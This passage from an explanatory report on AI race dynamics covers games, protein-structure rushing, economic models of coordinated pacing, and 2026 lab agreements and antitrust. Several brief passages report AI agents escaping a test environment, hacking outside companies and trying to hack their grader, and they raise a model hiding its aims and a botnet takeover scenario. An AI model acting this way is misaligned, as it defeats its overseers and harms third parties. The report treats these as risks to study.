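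Adding rivals had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Payoffs also differed in larger groups, so these figures are not a clean test of whether crowded races are more dangerous.

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the instructions made it risk-seeking, it took more risks when leading (63%) than when behind (50%), probably because players who often choose Unsafe end up in front. The same effect makes the human results on falling behind hard to interpret.

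The models may not have fully understood the game. In a separate test, a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race.

### Role-played races

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a more elaborate game, Intelligence Rising, between 2020 and 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Usually 8 to 12 people split into four teams, which play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two political or commercial actions and chooses what its researchers work on, which can include safety. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

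The company teams usually raced. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but near the end they either ignored it until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team delayed deploying its final AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, since at least 39 of the sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

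In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. This resembles some of the race models, in which a desperate follower makes a large lead dangerous.

However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The three facilitators had helped create the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and later wrote up the results. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players could also lose the game by delaying, but causing a catastrophe in it did them no real harm.

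Real labs have sometimes been more careful than these teams, as Anthropic was with its first Mythos models. The sessions are better evidence of how easily people who care about safety put it off when they are trying to win.

### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence from a real race comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team that publishes a protein's shape second still gets substantial credit, but its project is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receives 21% fewer citations than the first team's, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

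Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 protein structures from a public database that scores each one on objective measures of quality, such as how finely the experiment resolved the protein. They couldn't observe how much competition each team feared, so they predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts known before the project began, such as the species the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

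A protein at the 90th percentile of promise was about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than one at the 10th. Teams finished the structures of the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one at the edge of the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein checked in two ways whether promising proteins were just harder to work on. They adjusted for the size of each protein, which changed the result by only about 10%. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and which write papers on only 19% of their structures. These groups care less about being first, and the quality of their work fell much less as proteins became more promising. The difference between these groups and other teams implies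 that competition made work on promising proteins four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse.

Teams that turned out to have been in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were hardly any worse, which fits less well with the other findings. Hill and Stein reply that scientists rush because they fear a rival, but the data show only whether there was one. A survey experiment supports their explanation. Scientists from several fields read about an imaginary project in which the level of competition was varied at random, and those who thought it was highly competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

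About 35% of the structures from ordinary labs were not sharp enough for designing drugs. Other teams later made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Airlines and nuclear plants

Airlines and power companies compete for profit, but they don't win a prize for finishing first. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, had more accidents and other dangerous incidents. Competition could harm safety just by leaving companies short of money, though poor management could instead explain both the low profits and the accidents.

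Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examines what happened when regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity on the open market. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. Hausman compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that had not been sold. Safety didn't get worse, and by most measures it improved.

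A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while shut down, so an owner paid at market prices gains from preventing faults. Federal inspectors also work at every plant, and the government can order a reactor to close. But Hausman's data cover relatively minor events, so they can't show whether the sales changed the chance of a meltdown.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Protein structures | Airlines | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI |
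|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Later researchers | Passengers and the airline | The owner, and neighbours in a large accident | Customers, and everyone in a catastrophe |
| When faults show | On publication | Often only after an incident | Small faults quickly | Everyday errors quickly, hidden dangers perhaps too late |
| Who inspects | The database scores the work | Government | Government, on site | Mostly the lab and reviewers it admits |
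| Reward for coming second | Most of the credit | Ordinary profits | Ordinary profits | Billions in sales today, unknown after AGI |

The protein case suggests that making faults visible is not enough to prevent careless work. The database scores every structure, yet teams still rush because the first team gets the credit and somebody else pays to redo the work. A nuclear operator, by contrast, loses money when its own plant shuts down. AI labs likewise lose customers over everyday faults, but nearly all of the harm from a rare catastrophe would fall on other people.

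AI faults can also be much harder to see. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifiers, and a model that hid its aims from its developers could be even harder to catch.

Outside inspection of AI is growing but is still weaker than in aviation or nuclear power. METR can criticise a lab's conclusions, but it can't keep a model off the market the way an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

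AI companies share the rewards of today's market, which should reduce the pressure to rush but may not eliminate it. Biologists rush even though the runner-up loses only about a fifth of the citations. A lab that expects the first AGI to bring a permanent lead has far more reason to hurry than a biologist does.

In biology, a careful team can later solve a protein's structure again. An AI lab can often fix a chatbot after release too, but it can't undo an attack already carried out with the chatbot's help.

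## Whether rival labs can slow down together

No lab can undo the worst accidents, so labs that fear them might all gain by slowing down. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI spoke in favour of *pacing*, or deliberately developing AI more slowly than they could. Whether the labs could keep to an agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it and how soon its rivals would notice.

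### When two firms can hold back unaided

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can. A disaster is possible only once at least one firm's AI has got ahead of that knowledge. It could then happen at any moment, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

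Suppose racing adds 30 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth, a rival's racing subtracts 20, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both advance only as fast as safety knowledge, they avoid any risk of disaster, but their profits grow by only 5% a year. When the risk from racing is below 5% a year, both firms prefer to race, so no promise to hold back will last.

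If the risk is above 5%, both firms would do better by slowing down together. But a leader that slows to half speed alone gives up 15 percentage points of growth a year, so it will slow down alone for a while only if the risk is above 15%. Between 5% and 15%, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing can expect to earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to stop a firm from slowing down first.

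Two firms can hold back without a contract. Each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and if either exceeds it, both race from then on.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of a racing firm's speed, the 5% and 15% in the example would fall to 2% and 6%. Restraint is harder if it starts late, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause. If safety knowledge is already far behind, the leader faces a long and risky wait and prefers to keep racing.

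Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. A firm that raced unnoticed for six months while its rival kept to half speed would be three months ahead when the rival found out. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 15% a year and racing carries a 6% yearly risk, they can keep to the safe pace only if each learns of the other's progress within a year. At a 5.5% risk the limit is six months, and at 10% it is almost six years. If events moved four times as fast, these limits would be a quarter as long. Anthropic kept its first Mythos models from the public for about four months, which could be long enough to ruin an agreement in a fast-moving industry where the risk was barely high enough to justify one.

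Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR track their internal progress. Their model has only two firms and no outsiders. The only harm it counts from a disaster is the firms' lost profits, so firms that also cared about the public would find restraint easier.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

Showing rivals what a lab can do may backfire if the labs have no agreement. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a lab that has found proof of a dangerous ability, such as breaking into widely used software. If the lab warns the public, defenders can patch the software. But because dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, a rival that hears the warning also learns that the lab is probably close to something valuable, and may start its next training run sooner.

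In Ding's numerical example, a rival that hurries gains 10 if the lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, it loses 3, or 6 if the danger is real. With no news, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the lab is advanced, and it expects to lose 1.4 by hurrying. But 70% of labs that find the danger are advanced. If they all had to report it, the rival would expect to gain 7 − 6 = 1 by hurrying after a report. The report would make the rival hurry because it suggests that the lab is advanced, even though the danger itself is a reason to slow down.

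When warnings are voluntary, advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose. In one version of the example, 18% of the advanced labs that find a danger report it, compared with 28% of the others. The rival hurries after 61% of warnings, but warnings still slightly lower the risk of an accident. If an outside body pays labs much more to report, the rival hurries after every warning, and warnings raise the risk instead.

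Ding also finds that warnings reduce the risk whenever a lab gives them only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab would keep quiet if it expected its rival's haste to do more harm than the patches did good. In the example, 61% of public warnings make the rival hurry. Adding a private channel to defenders cuts that share to 8%, and the reporting system then prevents more than six times as many accidents.

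There is some evidence that labs react to each other this way. OpenAI has reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding doesn't claim that Anthropic's warning about Mythos in April changed OpenAI's plans, because public records can't show that. The argument also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lab's lead were too big to close, the rival could respond to the same news by giving up.

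### What a common rule would change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much three labs could reduce the danger by slowing down together. Its model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous AI systems arrive.

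| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the contest between them to produce that result. If the risk of racing were below about 12%, no contest in the model would be strong enough to make labs spend that much. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for a catastrophe, though they don't ask about this period. The full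 common rule would also nearly halt research. With a one-year limit on the delay, which seems easier to imagine, the risk is still 47%.

A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the benefit is about 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together. The delay costs a lab about 0.25%, because it receives its profits later. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month whenever it reduces the accumulated risk by at least that much. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.75%. It also loses ground to its rivals by waiting, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 percentage points, to 8.25%.

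The contest between labs and each lab's disregard for the danger it causes others both raise the risk, and the share attributed to the contest depends on which problem is removed first. If speed no longer helped a lab win, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule brings. If each lab first had to count all the danger it caused, the risk would fall to 33%, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the improvement. The two problems multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement. If the risk of racing is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the danger that labs impose on each other matters more.

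One lab's restraint achieves much less. If a single lab adopts the common rule's share of 0.06%, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Most of that drop comes from the careful lab no longer adding to the danger, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not slowed. The rivals have little reason to stop, because they are still racing each other for the prize.

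In Gan's model, the labs would also slow to the common pace if each published every capability advance at once. No lab could then get ahead, and each would feel the full effect of its research on the shared danger. Real open releases come late and leave much out. They would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### From a promise to step aside to a one-page accord

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Stepping aside can reduce risk more than slowing down alone, because it removes a competitor. In Gan's example, the risk is 75% with three racing labs and 53% with two. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough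 to deserve help, and it is hard to judge a competitor fairly. OpenAI and Anthropic were still racing when they drew level this November.

The 2026 proposals ask all the labs to act together. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

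A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by a later count (Willison, 2026). SmarterX lists Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI lab among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask any lab to slow down. OpenAI supported the letter, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

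In September Amodei wrote that the time had come. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by OpenAI's escaped agents, which had worked as a group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

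Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on their speed, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to give evaluators this access regardless of what its rivals did, but it did not make the same promise about limiting its speed.

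On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though it allows that laws might follow. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Amodei called the accord only "a start".

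The accord does not mention how fast labs develop, so Gan expects it not to slow the race, though its audits could lead labs to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, which would offset some of the benefit. Real labs would probably speed up less, because that would leave no compute for customers, whose payments the model leaves out.

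### Agreeing on what to limit

In the second part of his essay, in November, Amodei described a law for frontier labs that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. A lab might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Since GPT-4, leading models have typically stayed ahead for about 86 days, so a lab that waited alone could lose its whole lead, but the leader could stay ahead if every lab had to wait.

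OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* describes their plan for labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed. Perplexity is useful for this because it is a single number that falls fairly steadily as models improve.

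Four days later Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on the problem with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit that allowed OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, would also have allowed the much stronger o3, whose pretraining loss was about the same. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, whose effects it doesn't capture. Labs could be compared only if they all used the same text, and a lab that knew the text could train on it.

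A waiting period avoids some of these problems because evaluators can measure it in days. They would still have to decide whether a model was "much stronger" and check that nobody used the model in research before the period ended.

### Checking that rivals keep their word

Inspectors can see a large data centre from outside, but they can't tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a secret model. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the labs, as some countries put supervisors inside banks. METR has spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, so a willing lab can allow this kind of inspection.

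METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could easily have been 1.3 or 3 times. An evaluator with that much uncertainty would catch a lab that completely ignored a limit on how fast it could improve its models, but could miss one that exceeded the limit by a fifth. Anthropic also withheld most of the strongest evidence from the public. Rivals would have to trust an evaluator, but it could then tell them that a lab had kept its promise without revealing how the lab's models work, much as Ding's private channel lets a lab warn defenders without alerting competitors.

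A lab may be tempted to cheat even when its rivals comply. Gan points out that if every lab slows down equally, a lab that secretly speeds up gains as much ground as it would in an open race.

### Antitrust law

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let labs discuss safety (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

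The subscribers' suspicion has some basis in economics. Gan's common rule sets the pace that earns the three labs the most in total, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, and a cartel would choose its pace in the same way. A court would also have to weigh what customers lose by waiting longer for better AI and what the rest of the world gains by avoiding a disaster, neither of which is included in Gan's model.

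American law already allows some weighing of this kind. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the "rule of reason" to certain research ventures and standard-setting projects, so that a court weighs their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since slower research also means fewer new products for customers. The accord may raise the same issue, because it commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards.

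In the US Chamber of Commerce's November report *AI & Antitrust*, most of the antitrust experts who responded to a question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace for every lab would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because the labs would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

### Rivals outside the agreement

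A lab outside the agreement could use a slowdown to catch up, so the labs that slow down can gain only about as much time as their lead over it. Suppose they are six months ahead. If they stop completely, the outsider draws level in six months. If they slow to half speed, it needs a year, but in that year they make six months' worth of progress. Either way, they gain only six extra months before the outsider catches them.

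The best Chinese models have recently come out four to seven months after comparable American ones. Even allowing for unreleased models, that lead is probably shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research, so a Chinese lab that stayed outside an agreement and kept its old speed would catch up before that time was over. But if the lab depends on distilling the leaders' models or copying their methods, it will slow down when they do, and the agreement will provide more time.

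This may be why Amodei calls for both pacing and tougher measures against Chinese labs. In a statement that Willison describes, he warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's, and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If those measures lengthened the American lead, they would give American labs more time to be careful. But they could also make China less willing to offer the cooperation that Amodei's plan eventually needs.

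Washington and Beijing have agreed on little in public. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither statement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

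Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between China and the United States. If so, the two countries could hold back without trusting each other, as long as both feared a disaster enough and each could quickly see what the other was doing. But inspection would be much harder between countries than between two companies in California. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Such a threat would make cheating riskier, but acting on a mistaken accusation could start a war.

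### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

Some critics think the leading labs want rules mainly to keep others out. Fudenberg and Koh mention such warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House and the largest AI companies agreed in August on a voluntary framework for frontier models, and that smaller labs complained the rules were being kept private.

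Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. Evaluators and paperwork that cost $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by applying the rules only to models near the frontier. A required wait before using a much stronger model, for example, would not affect a lab whose best model is a year behind.

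The leaders could still benefit if the rules kept every lab in its present position. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Pacing favors the leader less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader slows down first and the follower goes at full speed until it has caught up. It would be hard to accuse a lab of protecting its lead if it accepted such a rule while it was ahead.
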